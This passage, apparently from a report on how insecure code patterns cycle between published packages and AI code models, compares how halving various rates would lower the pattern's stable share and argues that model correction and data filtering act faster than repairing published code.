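| **Package registries** | Registry operators and package maintainers | Survival of flawed package versions | At the next installation or update | Flawed code that people or models write themselves |

The feedback loop equation gives a rough comparison of these options. In the main example, halving the model's emission rate for any given corpus lowers the pattern's stable level from 20% to 8%. Halving the survival ratio, or filtering out half of the insecure examples before training, has almost the same effect. If better tutorials halved the human rate, the stable level would fall to 10%. Halving both the human rate and the model's emission rate would lower it to 4%.

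Some of these halvings are easier to achieve than others. A few AI companies control the models and filters behind much of the world's AI-written code, whereas the owners of many separate projects must act to repair published code. For a known pattern, correcting the model and filtering its training data are therefore likely to affect the loop sooner than repairing published code.
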